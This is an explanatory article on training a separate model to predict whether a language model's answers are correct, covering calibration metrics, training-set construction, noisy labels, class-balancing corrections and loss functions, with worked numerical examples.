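# Training a separate model to predict whether a language model's answers are correct, compared with verifiers that rerank maths solutions

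## What a correctness predictor does and how its probabilities are judged

A correctness predictor is a model that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be right. Developers usually build it by fine-tuning (further training) a second language model, or a copy of the one that gives the answers (the target model), on answers with correctness labels, which mark each answer as right or wrong. After training, the predictor reads a new question and answer, without the answer key, and outputs a number between 0 and 1.

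*Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) gives an early example. The chatbot BlenderBot was asked a trivia question about which German state contains Kiel and Lübeck, and it replied that Kiel is in Bavaria and Lübeck in Lower Saxony. A second model, trained to judge BlenderBot's answers, gave this one a 71% chance of being right. The answer was wrong, since both cities are in Schleswig-Holstein, but that alone doesn't make 71% a bad estimate. Even if the model's estimates are accurate, about 29 in 100 answers rated at 71% will be wrong. Judging such estimates requires many answers and more than one kind of measurement.

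### What the number is for

The predictor estimates P(correct | question, answer). In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) call any system that produces this estimate a correctness model, and they distinguish the full response from the answer inside it. On a multiple-choice test, the response may be a paragraph of reasoning and the answer a single letter. The label records only whether the letter is correct, but the predictor can use the reasoning too. Since the label has only two values, learning to predict it is a binary classification problem, as Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*.

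This probability is different from the one a language model assigns to its own words, which can be low for a correct answer if the model favours another wording with much the same meaning. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, give an example in which the right description of a character was "devoted". Their model gave that word a probability of 0.04 and gave "dedicated" 0.94.

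Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the need for confidence estimates with a medical question from someone whose test shows high cortisol and low ACTH. An answer with no stated confidence gives that person nothing to act on, and one with misplaced confidence is dangerous. With a usable probability that the answer is correct, a system can show the answer, abstain, or hand the question to a person. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) wrote in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that an automated diagnosis system should pass control to doctors when its confidence is low.

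A scoring rule makes the choice exact. In the one that Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use, a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns nothing. The threshold τ expresses how costly mistakes are. If an answer is right with probability p, showing it has an expected payoff of

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ,

so the system should answer when p is above τ and abstain otherwise. With τ at 0.65, the Kiel answer has an expected payoff of 0.06 and the system should show it. With τ at 0.85 the payoff is −0.14 and it should abstain. Where a person can take over, the value of that person's answer, minus the cost of their time, replaces the zero for abstaining.

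The rule only works if p is a real frequency. A score that merely runs higher for better answers cannot go into the formula.

### Calibration

Guo and colleagues call a predictor perfectly calibrated if, for every p, a proportion p of the answers given a score of p are right. Of 100 answers scored 0.8, for example, about 80 should be right. Calibration depends on the population of questions as well as the predictor, so a single answer can't confirm or refute it, and even a handful provide little evidence. Mielke and colleagues' predictor scored seven test answers above 0.7, averaging 0.74, and four were right. If the predictor were perfectly calibrated, four or fewer would be right roughly one time in four, so this result is only weak evidence of overconfidence.

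Few answers share exactly the same score, so researchers sort them into bins of similar scores. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues took from earlier work by Naeini and colleagues (2015):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of answers, B_m is the set of answers in bin m, acc is the share of those answers that are right, and conf is their average score. The ECE is the average gap between acc and conf across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each, and its best possible value is zero.

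Take ten invented answers, seven of them right, and five bins of width 0.2. Two of the bins are empty.

| Bin | Scores | Right | Average score | Accuracy | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | all five | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.65 | the two at 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 × 0.3 = 0 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.15, 0.05 | neither | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

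The ECE is 0.04 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.06.

That figure depends on the bins. If all ten answers go into one bin, the average score is 0.68, the accuracy is 0.70 and the ECE falls to 0.02. With twenty bins of width 0.05, the ECE rises to 0.20, mostly because the wrong answer scored at 0.70 no longer shares a bin with the right ones scored at 0.65. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) list this sensitivity as a drawback in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*. A large test set reduces the problem, but two ECE figures are comparable only if they use the same binning.

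### Discrimination

A predictor can be calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. That ability is called discrimination, and it depends only on the order of the scores. The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right answers that score above a cutoff against the share of wrong answers that do, as the cutoff moves. Terven and colleagues explain the area more simply as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ordering gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

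Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In the invented example, the right answer has the higher probability in 19 of these pairs. In the other two, the wrong answer at 0.70 was given a higher probability than the two right answers at 0.65. The AUROC is therefore 19/21, or about 0.90.

A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome:

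$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The ten answers give 0.08. Writing 0.5 beside every answer always yields 0.25, which is a handy mark to hold other results against. The Brier score needs no bins, but it mixes calibration with discrimination, so Terven and colleagues warn against reading an improvement in it as better calibration.

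Applying two altered predictors to the same ten answers shows that the properties are separate. The first predictor outputs 0.70 for every answer, and the second outputs half of each original score.

| Predictor | ECE (five bins) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 0.70 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Half of each original score | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

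The constant predictor has the best ECE in the table but is useless for choosing among answers. A system using it would release all ten answers at a threshold of 0.65 and none at 0.75. Halving the original scores preserves their order, so the AUROC is unchanged. But the highest score is now 0.475, and a system that follows the payoff rule at 0.65 would release no answers.

The constant predictor's fault is the more serious one. Anyone with some labelled answers can discover that the halved scores are too low and scale them back up. Rescaling can't fix the constant predictor, because its scores contain no information about which answers are wrong. An ECE reported without an AUROC is therefore nearly uninformative.

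Real predictors show the same split between ordering and calibration. Xiao and colleagues scored database queries that Llama3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, had written from plain-language requests. Their baseline was P(True), the probability a model puts on "yes" when a prompt asks whether the answer is correct. It had an AUROC of 0.891 and an ECE of 0.352, so it ordered the queries well but its probabilities were badly wrong. A predictor fine-tuned on labelled queries raised the AUROC only to 0.901 but cut the ECE to 0.028. The share of queries correctly classed as right or wrong rose from 59.5% to 87.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from better calibration, since the ordering had hardly changed.

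In Terven and colleagues' trivia experiment, the main limitation was how well the scores ranked correct answers above wrong ones. They scored 1,784 answers from Qwen3-14B with the model's own P(True) and got a Brier score of 0.314, worse than assigning every answer a probability of 0.5. Correcting the scores with a simple curve fitted to 500 held-out questions lowered the Brier score to 0.189, but the AUROC stayed at 0.779 because the curve preserves the order. A separately fine-tuned predictor had an AUROC of 0.852 and, after the same correction, a Brier score of 0.154. The difference matters most when mistakes have serious consequences. At a threshold of 0.85, the corrected P(True) scores allowed answers to only 2 of 2,000 questions. The fine-tuned predictor allowed answers to 20.9% of them, and 11.3% of those answers were wrong.

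These results are for models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Most published evidence on correctness predictors covers open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and it may not apply to the strongest current systems.

### Where the idea came from

Around 2020, several groups found that question-answering models were poor at indicating how reliable their answers were. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a calibrator on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar material to detect questions that a model would get wrong. Their system could answer 56% of the questions while maintaining 80% accuracy, compared with 48% when it relied on the model's own probabilities.

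Jiang and colleagues measured the problem in the text-generating models T5, BART and GPT-2. For each question, they computed the probability the model gave each candidate answer and rescaled these probabilities to sum to one. UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned on many question-answering datasets, chose the right candidate 76.9% of the time on multiple-choice datasets not used to calibrate it, with an ECE of 0.095. On a harder collection, its accuracy was 43.7% and its ECE was 0.222. Most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 whether or not it was right. For example, it put essentially all its probability on respiration and none on photosynthesis when asked which process produces oxygen and sugar.

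A combination of remedies, including further fine-tuning and rescaling the probabilities, reduced the 0.095 to 0.044 but lowered accuracy by about two points. The remedies mostly adjusted the answering model's own probabilities.

Mielke and colleagues trained a separate network, called a calibrator, to predict whether answers from the chatbot BlenderBot were correct, then used its output to change how BlenderBot phrased them. BlenderBot, which has 2.7 billion parameters, got 4.8% of the test trivia questions right but phrased about 29% of its answers confidently. The calibrator was a small network that took BlenderBot's hidden states, the internal vectors the model computes while reading the question and writing the answer, and produced a probability that the answer was correct. They trained it on 50,000 trivia questions with BlenderBot's replies. A program labelled each reply by checking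 whether it contained the accepted answer.

The researchers also fine-tuned BlenderBot to rewrite a reply in a more or less confident tone while keeping its content. If the calibrator's probability was above 0.375, the system produced a confident version, and otherwise a hedged one. They chose that cutoff using 1,000 test questions, which they left out of the final evaluation.

Among answers that human annotators judged confident, the share that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, mainly because the system sounded confident far less often. Of 3,793 answers, 1,062 sounded confident before and 72 afterwards, so the number that were both confident and right fell from about 145 to 28. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 5.1%. This is a sensible tradeoff for a chatbot that is nearly always wrong, though most of its confident answers were still false.

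The calibrator's ECE was only 0.018, but 4.8% of answers were right, so a constant prediction of 4.8% would have had an ECE close to zero. The average negative log-likelihood is a better guide here because, like the Brier score, it penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. The calibrator scored 0.165 and the constant prediction would have scored about 0.19, so the calibrator had learned something, though not a great deal. A version that used only the hidden states for the question had a lower ECE (0.006) but a worse negative log-likelihood (0.180), so judging by ECE alone would have favoured ignoring the answer.

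Later predictors did not need hidden states. In *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, by Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), the second model reads only the text of the question and the target model's output, so it can also be used on commercial systems whose internals are closed. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues name Mielke and colleagues' calibrator as the work most similar to theirs.

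Maths verifiers learn from the same kind of label. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained theirs on sampled solutions marked right or wrong by their final answers. However, a verifier is used to pick the highest-scored of many solutions to one problem, which depends on the order of the scores and does not require calibrated probabilities.

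## Building a training set of correct and incorrect answers

Each training example for a correctness predictor consists of a question, an answer from the target model and a correctness label. Producing the label requires a reference answer from the answer key, which is never given to the predictor.

Each question needs a reference answer, so researchers mostly take their questions from benchmarks, which are published question sets with answer keys. Kapoor and colleagues restrict their method to fact-based questions. A request for a story has no answer key, and they warn that confidence scores for such output could mislead people.

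Developers then run the target model on the questions and record its answers. The prompt should match the one in the finished system, because a different prompt can produce different mistakes. They label every answer, then divide the set into training and test parts.

Researchers have to split the data by question, so that all answers to the same question go into either the training set or the test set. Suppose Llama and Qwen both correctly answer C to a multiple-choice question. If Llama's answer is in the training set and Qwen's is in the test set, the predictor can memorise that C is correct and give Qwen's answer a high score. It would then do well on the test without being able to judge answers to new questions. Two answers to the same question from one model can cause the same leak.

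### Two published set-ups

Kapoor and colleagues drew about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmarks covering school science, common sense, reading comprehension, maths word problems and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their target models were LLaMA-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion), and a version of each further trained to follow instructions. Every model answered by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) and so gives one fixed answer per question.

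They held out 2,000 examples for post-hoc calibration, which adjusts the predictor's probabilities after training. They tested the predictor on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects and is not among the 16 training benchmarks. They used both the original questions and an open-ended version without the answer options. A program checked the multiple-choice answers against the key. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the open-ended answers, replying yes or no when given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer.

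Xiao and colleagues used fewer benchmarks and more target models. Ten models from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, answered the MMLU questions. Eight of them also answered trivia questions from TriviaQA. This gave 18 datasets, one for each pairing of a model with a benchmark.

The models wrote free-form responses even to multiple-choice questions. MMLU responses averaged 198 tokens, and some maths responses exceeded 1,000. A judge model with access to the reference answer graded each response. About 70% of each dataset, close to 10,000 examples, was used for training, 5% for post-hoc calibration and 25%, about 3,500 examples, for testing. All the datasets from one benchmark divided the questions in the same way, so no question used to train on one model's responses appeared in the test set for another model. Each training example contains the target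 model's name, the question, the response, a prompt about whether the response is correct, and finally the label "yes" or "no".

Xiao and colleagues' main test measures how a predictor does on new questions from a benchmark it has trained on. Kapoor and colleagues' test is harder because the questions come from a benchmark the predictor hasn't trained on. Good calibration on the easier kind of test is weaker evidence about how the predictor will do on questions from real users.

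### Where the wrong answers come from

In both set-ups, the wrong answers are mistakes that the target models themselves made. Wrong answers are easier to get from multiple-choice benchmarks, since every question comes with several wrong options.

Kapoor and colleagues kept the questions and the original labels but replaced every answer with a wrong option. A question that the target model had got right was still labelled "right", even though the answer shown was now wrong. The answers therefore gave no clue to the labels, and the predictor could learn only which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. It still did about as well as a small network that reads the target model's internal features without changing them. But it did much worse than a predictor trained on the original answers, which suggests that predictors learn something from real answers beyond how difficult the questions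 are.

A predictor trained with reference answers labelled right and the supplied options labelled wrong could learn to recognise true answers, but not which mistakes the target model makes or how often. The share of right answers would reflect the developer's choices rather than the model's accuracy. The predictor might also learn to recognise the style of an answer key.

Small differences in wording affect confidence, at least in models without this training. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave answers to five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms for many answers. On average, the models' confidence was 0.114 higher for the main reference form than for the first listed alternative, though both were correct. The main form was also closer to the models' own wording,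 matching their correct answers in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative.

Another source of incorrect answers is other models' mistakes. These are more realistic than an examiner's wrong options, but they may be easier to spot than the target model's own mistakes. Kim and Kang found that, on questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and rated its own about as highly as the reference answer. If the predictor starts as a copy of the target model, a training set without the target's own mistakes would leave out the mistakes the predictor is most likely to miss.

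Kim and Kang recommend calibrating a check on answers from the same source as the answers it will be used on. Their experiments concern confidence that models state without fine-tuning, so they don't show how much worse a trained predictor would be if its training answers came from a different source. Still, the target model's own answers are the safest choice. They are easy to generate, but labelling them takes much more work.

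### One answer per question or many

Greedy decoding gives one answer per question, while sampling, which chooses each token at random according to its probability, can give many different answers. Developers of maths verifiers have sampled 100 solutions to each problem. Ulmer and colleagues instead kept one answer per question and averaged the labels over clusters of similar questions.

Collecting several answers to the same question is most useful when some are right and some are wrong. The question's difficulty can't explain that difference, so the predictor has to use the answers themselves. With only one answer per question, the predictor can rely more on learning which topics are hard.

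Extra answers sampled for the same question often repeat the first, and labelling those repeats adds very little to the training set. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 TriviaQA questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then sampled three more answers to each question. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight recurred in all three extra answers.

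A formula from survey sampling gives a sense of the loss. If each of n questions has k answers, and the labels within a question have correlation ρ, the set is worth about

$$\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent answers for estimating an average such as accuracy. Ten answers to each of 1,000 questions, with ρ at 0.5, are worth about 1,800 answers to separate questions rather than 10,000. The same discount applies to the test set, where repeated answers make a result look more certain than it is.

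Xiao and colleagues found that a predictor trained on eight models' answers to each MMLU question had an average AUROC of 0.866, against 0.825 for predictors trained on one model's answers. This is the closest evidence from trained predictors on the value of repeated samples from one model, but it is inconclusive because the comparison changes the variety of models as well as the number of answers. When labels are expensive, it is better to add new questions before adding more answers to the same questions. Sampled answers can be less accurate than greedy ones, so a predictor for a system that shows greedy answers should have greedy answers in its training and test sets.

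### When the labels are wrong

The simplest way to label an answer is to compare its text with the reference. Exact matching rejects "NYC" when the reference is "New York City". Accepting any answer that contains the reference still rejects "NYC", and it also accepts some wrong answers, since a model can list several answers and happen to include the right one. In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, the question asks for the word for moving quickly on foot, and the model's wrong answer, "a bank run", contains the reference, "run".

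The rule for marking answers correct can change how good a confidence score appears. Kim and Kang compared the confidence that models stated in words with the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Their usual rule counted an answer as correct if it equalled an accepted answer or if either text contained the other. Switching to exact matching lowered measured accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points across 15 combinations of model and dataset. The stated confidence was too high and the token probabilities, read after the bare question, were mostly too low, so the lower accuracy made the stated confidence look worse and the token probabilities look better. The difference between their expected calibration errors (ECEs) changed by 0.181 on average, although the answers and both scores were the same.

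A judge model can allow for different wordings. Kapoor and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to ignore small differences in formatting but to reject a response that gives two different answers. To check the judge, some of the researchers graded LLaMA-2 13B's answers in five MMLU subjects by hand. They then compared the accuracy found by each automatic method with the accuracy found by people. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

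| Labelling method | Average | Maths | Chemistry | Anatomy | Philosophy | Religions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 14.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.7 | 14.8 | 5.4 | 14.8 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Text contains the reference | 16.8 | 12.4 | 13.8 | 13.3 | 22.8 | 21.6 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, chosen for its speed and cost, was better than text matching on average but worse in anatomy and maths. A gap of 14.8 points in the table means that at least 14.8% of the labels differ from the human ones. The true share could be higher, because a right answer marked wrong and a wrong answer marked right cancel out when accuracy is calculated. Xiao and colleagues thank a colleague for helping to validate their judge but give no agreement figure.

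Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and a judge correctly labels 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. It marks 76 right answers and 2 wrong ones as correct, so measured accuracy is 78%, only two points too low, even though six labels are wrong. Four of the 22 answers marked wrong are actually right, so 18% of the predictor's examples of mistakes are mislabelled.

These errors carry over to the predictor's probabilities. If the judge's error rates are the same for all answers, a predictor that fits the labels perfectly will output

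q = 0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.85p

for an answer whose real chance of being right is p. An answer that is certain to be right gets 0.95, and one that is certain to be wrong gets 0.10. The order of the answers survives, but a system with a threshold of 0.96 would never show any of them. A test with labels from the same judge wouldn't reveal the problem, because the predictor would agree with those labels.

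Solving the equation for p undoes the distortion, and the same step corrects the overall accuracy from 0.78 to (0.78 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.80. This requires a sample of human-labelled answers to estimate how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) correct measured scores this way in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, with confidence intervals that allow for the limited size of both the test set and the human-labelled sample.

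The correction is less reliable if the judge makes more errors on some kinds of answer than others. If the judge favours long responses, for example, the predictor would learn to favour them too. Random errors do less harm. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) flipped 30% of the evaluation labels at random, and one 7-billion-parameter model's discrimination score fell only from 20.90 to 18.42.

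#### What audits have found

Meyer and colleagues audited their TriviaQA labels by reading every answer that text matching had marked wrong. Four of DeepSeek's 14 such answers were right, and another concerned the disputed origin of French fries, a question they dropped for both models. Three of Sonnet's 12 were right. In one case the model had written "Hazell" where the answer key had "James Hazell". In another, the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer of eight was correct.

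On the remaining 99 questions, DeepSeek's accuracy was 90.9% and Sonnet's was 91.9%, compared with 86% and 88% before the audit. Meyer and colleagues also report that calibration improved substantially, although they don't give the earlier ECE. An improvement makes sense, because a correct answer given with high confidence but labelled "wrong" looks like overconfidence. It is also plausible that the improvement was large, since changing four labels out of 99 can move the ECE by up to 0.04, and DeepSeek's ECE after the audit was only 0.029.

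The audit was small and checked only one kind of error. Any wrong answers that text matching had accepted stayed labelled as correct, so the corrected accuracies may be slightly too high.

In a second exercise, Meyer and colleagues used Sonnet to check 100 biographical claims against Wikipedia articles. Sonnet labelled 20 as contradicted, but after reading those 20, the researchers changed 15 to either supported or lacking enough evidence. Three-quarters of the claims that a predictor would have been trained to treat as false were therefore mislabelled.

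Harder benchmarks can have less accurate answer keys. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written to be difficult for the strongest models. They accepted 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose original question or answer had been wrong. Some of the revisions changed the question as well as the answer, so correcting the answer key accounts for only part of the gain.

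Other automatic labels have been more accurate. One of the researchers behind *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, checked 420 items and found one labelling error, not counting failures to extract a model's answer from its response. Correcting the error moved the benchmark's main average from 0.170 to 0.161. In one experiment, however, extraction failures accounted for all 35 disagreements among 220 items. In a correctness dataset, these failures can produce wrong labels just as easily as bad judgements can.

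Errors in the answer key become a bigger problem as the target model improves. If the key is wrong for 2% of questions and the model is right 98% of the time, about half of the answers marked wrong will be correct. Developers with limited time should therefore check the answers in the smaller class first, along with a sample from the larger one.

### When right answers outnumber wrong ones

Gemma3-27B, one of Xiao and colleagues' target models, answered 78.8% of MMLU questions correctly. With a model like that, a predictor can be right nearly 80% of the time by calling every answer correct. Balancing the training set by discarding correct answers until half of those left are wrong makes the predictor overestimate how common mistakes are, so the probabilities of correctness it outputs are too low.

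When most answers are right, balancing the training set makes the predictor underestimate the chance that an answer is right. Suppose a developer has 1,000 answers, 800 of them right, and balances the set by keeping all 200 wrong answers and a random 200 of the right ones. In a group of 50 similar answers, 40 right and 10 wrong, the chance that an answer is right is 0.80. Because the developer keeps only a quarter of the right answers, about 10 right and 10 wrong answers remain in this group, and the predictor learns to output 0.50.

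Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let x be a question with its answer, and let π be the share of all answers that are right. The odds that this answer is right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid x)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid\text{right})}{P(x\mid\text{wrong})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Discarding right answers at random changes π to a new value, π_t, in the training set. It doesn't change what right answers or wrong answers look like, so the first fraction on the right-hand side stays the same. Dividing the equation for the real population by the equation for the training set removes that fraction:

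$$\text{true odds}=\text{predictor's odds}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}$$

With 80% of answers right in reality and 50% in training, the multiplier is (0.8/0.2) / (0.5/0.5) = 4.

| Predictor's output | Its odds | Odds × 4 | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 16 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 76 | 0.99 |

The correction can affect which answers a system withholds, though it doesn't change the AUROC. For example, a system with a threshold of 0.75 would withhold an answer with an uncorrected output of 0.50, even though such answers are right 80% of the time.

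This adjustment is much older than language models. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) applies a version of it to decision trees and credits Elkan (2001) with formally deriving an equivalent method. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) recommends it for medical predictors whose training data contain a higher proportion of sick people than the population does.

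Correcting for balanced training data doesn't fix a predictor's other errors. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error stays the same size in log odds but can grow or shrink as a probability. If a predictor trained on balanced data outputs 0.25 where 0.20 would be accurate, the correction turns these into 0.57 and 0.50, so the error grows from 0.05 to 0.07. If it outputs 0.85 where 0.80 would be accurate, they become 0.96 and 0.94, and the error shrinks to about 0.02.

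The formula holds only if the developer chose which examples to keep by label alone. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports a case where it failed. The researchers balanced data for tree-based classifiers with SMOTE, a method that invents new examples of the rare class by blending existing ones. This changed the mix of examples in the rare class as well as their number. Applying the formula left the AUROC at 0.863, as expected, but didn't improve the ECE.

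Some common ways of collecting more wrong answers break the same condition. Adding mistakes from a harder benchmark or wrong options written by an examiner changes what wrong answers look like. Removing easy questions changes the right answers more than the wrong ones. The remedy in each case is to fit the correction to labelled answers from the real population.

The simplest policy is to keep the natural proportions of correct and incorrect answers. Xiao and colleagues did this for each model, and their single-model predictors had an average ECE of 0.026 on MMLU before any post-hoc calibration. If developers do balance the training set, they should first split the questions into training and test sets, then leave the test set unbalanced. On a balanced test set, outputs that are too low for the original data would look perfectly calibrated. Developers also need the natural proportions to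 calculate π.

### How many examples to label

Labels can be expensive, especially when only specialists can tell whether an answer is right. To measure how much performance drops with a smaller training set, Kapoor and colleagues trained predictors on between 200 and about 20,000 examples and tested them on open-ended MMLU questions.

About 1,000 examples were enough to beat the simpler methods, including P(True) and agreement among sampled answers, and worked almost as well as 20,000. Calibration and discrimination continued to improve with more data, but the gains shrank after about 5,000 examples.

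These figures come from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which make many mistakes. For a stronger target model, the number of wrong answers may be a better guide than the total number of answers. Collecting 200 mistakes takes about 1,000 labelled answers from a model that is right 80% of the time, and about 4,000 from one that is right 95% of the time.

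## Fine-tuning the predictor

To train the predictor, developers turn each labelled answer into a short text that ends with the label. For BlenderBot's answer about Kiel and Lübeck, the text might look like this:

> Question: Which German state contains Kiel and Lübeck?
>
> Answer: Kiel is in Bavaria and Lübeck is in Lower Saxony.
>
> Is this answer correct, yes or no? **no**

The final "no" is the label, which the predictor learns to predict from the preceding text. After training, the predictor receives the same text without the last word and outputs the probability that this word would be "yes".

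Xiao and colleagues use a similar layout. Kapoor and colleagues pose the question as a numbered choice, so their predictor's last token is "i" for no or "ii" for yes.

### From two tokens to one probability

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If only the tokens for yes and no count, with logits z_yes and z_no, the probability that the answer is correct is

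$$\hat{p}=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}})}}$$

With logits of 1.0 for "yes" and 2.2 for "no", the probability of "yes" is 0.23 when only those two tokens are counted. Xiao and colleagues instead use the probability of "yes" among all tokens, which is lower if the model also gives some probability to other tokens, such as "Yes" with a capital letter. Training pushes the probability of those other tokens towards zero, so the two methods should nearly agree by the end.

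The predictor needs only one pass through the text because it doesn't have to write anything. Xiao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter predictor judged 3,511 MMLU responses in 7.3 minutes.

The training loss for each example is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gives to the true label. If the predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.23, the loss is 0.26 when the true label is "no" and 1.47 when it is "yes".

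Xiao and colleagues apply the loss only to this last token. Ordinary fine-tuning would also compute a loss for every token in the question and the response. With responses of about 200 tokens, the label would supply less than 1% of the terms in the loss, so training would mostly teach the predictor to imitate the target model's answers, including the wrong ones. The predictor can still learn to read answers better when those tokens are left out of the loss, because its prediction of the last token depends on how it processes all the earlier ones, and training changes that processing.

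### Why the loss favours calibrated probabilities

Suppose the predictor can't tell a large group of answers apart, and a proportion p of them are right. It has to give them all the same probability, p̂. The average cross-entropy for the group is

$$L(\hat{p})=-p\ln\hat{p}-(1-p)\ln(1-\hat{p})$$

where the right answers contribute the first term and the wrong answers the second. The slope of this function is

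$$L'(\hat{p})=\frac{\hat{p}-p}{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}$$

The slope is negative when p̂ is below p and positive when p̂ is above it, so the loss is lowest when p̂ equals p.

Squared error has its minimum in the same place:

$$p(1-\hat{p})^2+(1-p)\hat{p}^2=(\hat{p}-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The predictor can't change p(1 − p) without telling the answers apart, so the best it can do is make the first term zero.

Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Absolute error, the distance between the output and the label, doesn't have it. Its average is p(1 − p̂) + (1 − p)p̂, which is linear in p̂, so it is lowest at p̂ = 0 or p̂ = 1 unless p is exactly 0.5. The table shows the average losses for a group in which 80% of the answers are right.

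| Output | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Cross-entropy and squared error are lowest at 0.80, while absolute error keeps falling as the output approaches 1.

A predictor that outputs the true proportion of right answers for every group is calibrated, even if its only group is the whole set of answers. Smaller groups, with answers more uniformly right or wrong, reduce the loss further. If 70% of all answers are right, the p(1 − p) term is 0.21 for a predictor that can't separate right answers from wrong ones and zero for one that separates them perfectly. Minimising the loss therefore improves discrimination as well as calibration.

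Kapoor and colleagues expect ordinary language-model training to calibrate the probabilities of single tokens, citing work on scoring rules by Gneiting and Raftery (2007). Putting the label in one token should therefore help calibrate the predictor too.

A method can improve calibration without a proper loss, however. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, adjusted the target model's own token probabilities instead of training a separate judge. They added one linear layer to the model's final hidden states, which increased the number of parameters by less than 2%. For each question, their loss compares the probability of a right answer with the probabilities of sampled wrong ones. Each comparison contributes

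$$\max\bigl(0,\;1+\hat{p}_{\text{wrong}}-\hat{p}_{\text{right}}\bigr)$$

Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the second expression never drops below zero. The loss therefore keeps falling until the right answer has a probability of 1 and the wrong one has 0, however uncertain the question is. Liu and colleagues nevertheless report that the method lowered Llama2-7B's average ECE by as much as 30%. One possible reason is that a single layer can't push the probabilities to those extremes. If so, the good calibration came from this limit, and a more flexible model trained with the same loss could become badly overconfident.

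### Why predictors still become overconfident

The derivation assumes an unlimited supply of answers, but a training set has only a few of each kind. If three similar answers each have an 80% chance of being right, all three will be right about half the time, since 0.8³ is 0.51. When that happens, the training loss keeps falling as the predictor's output for these answers approaches 1.

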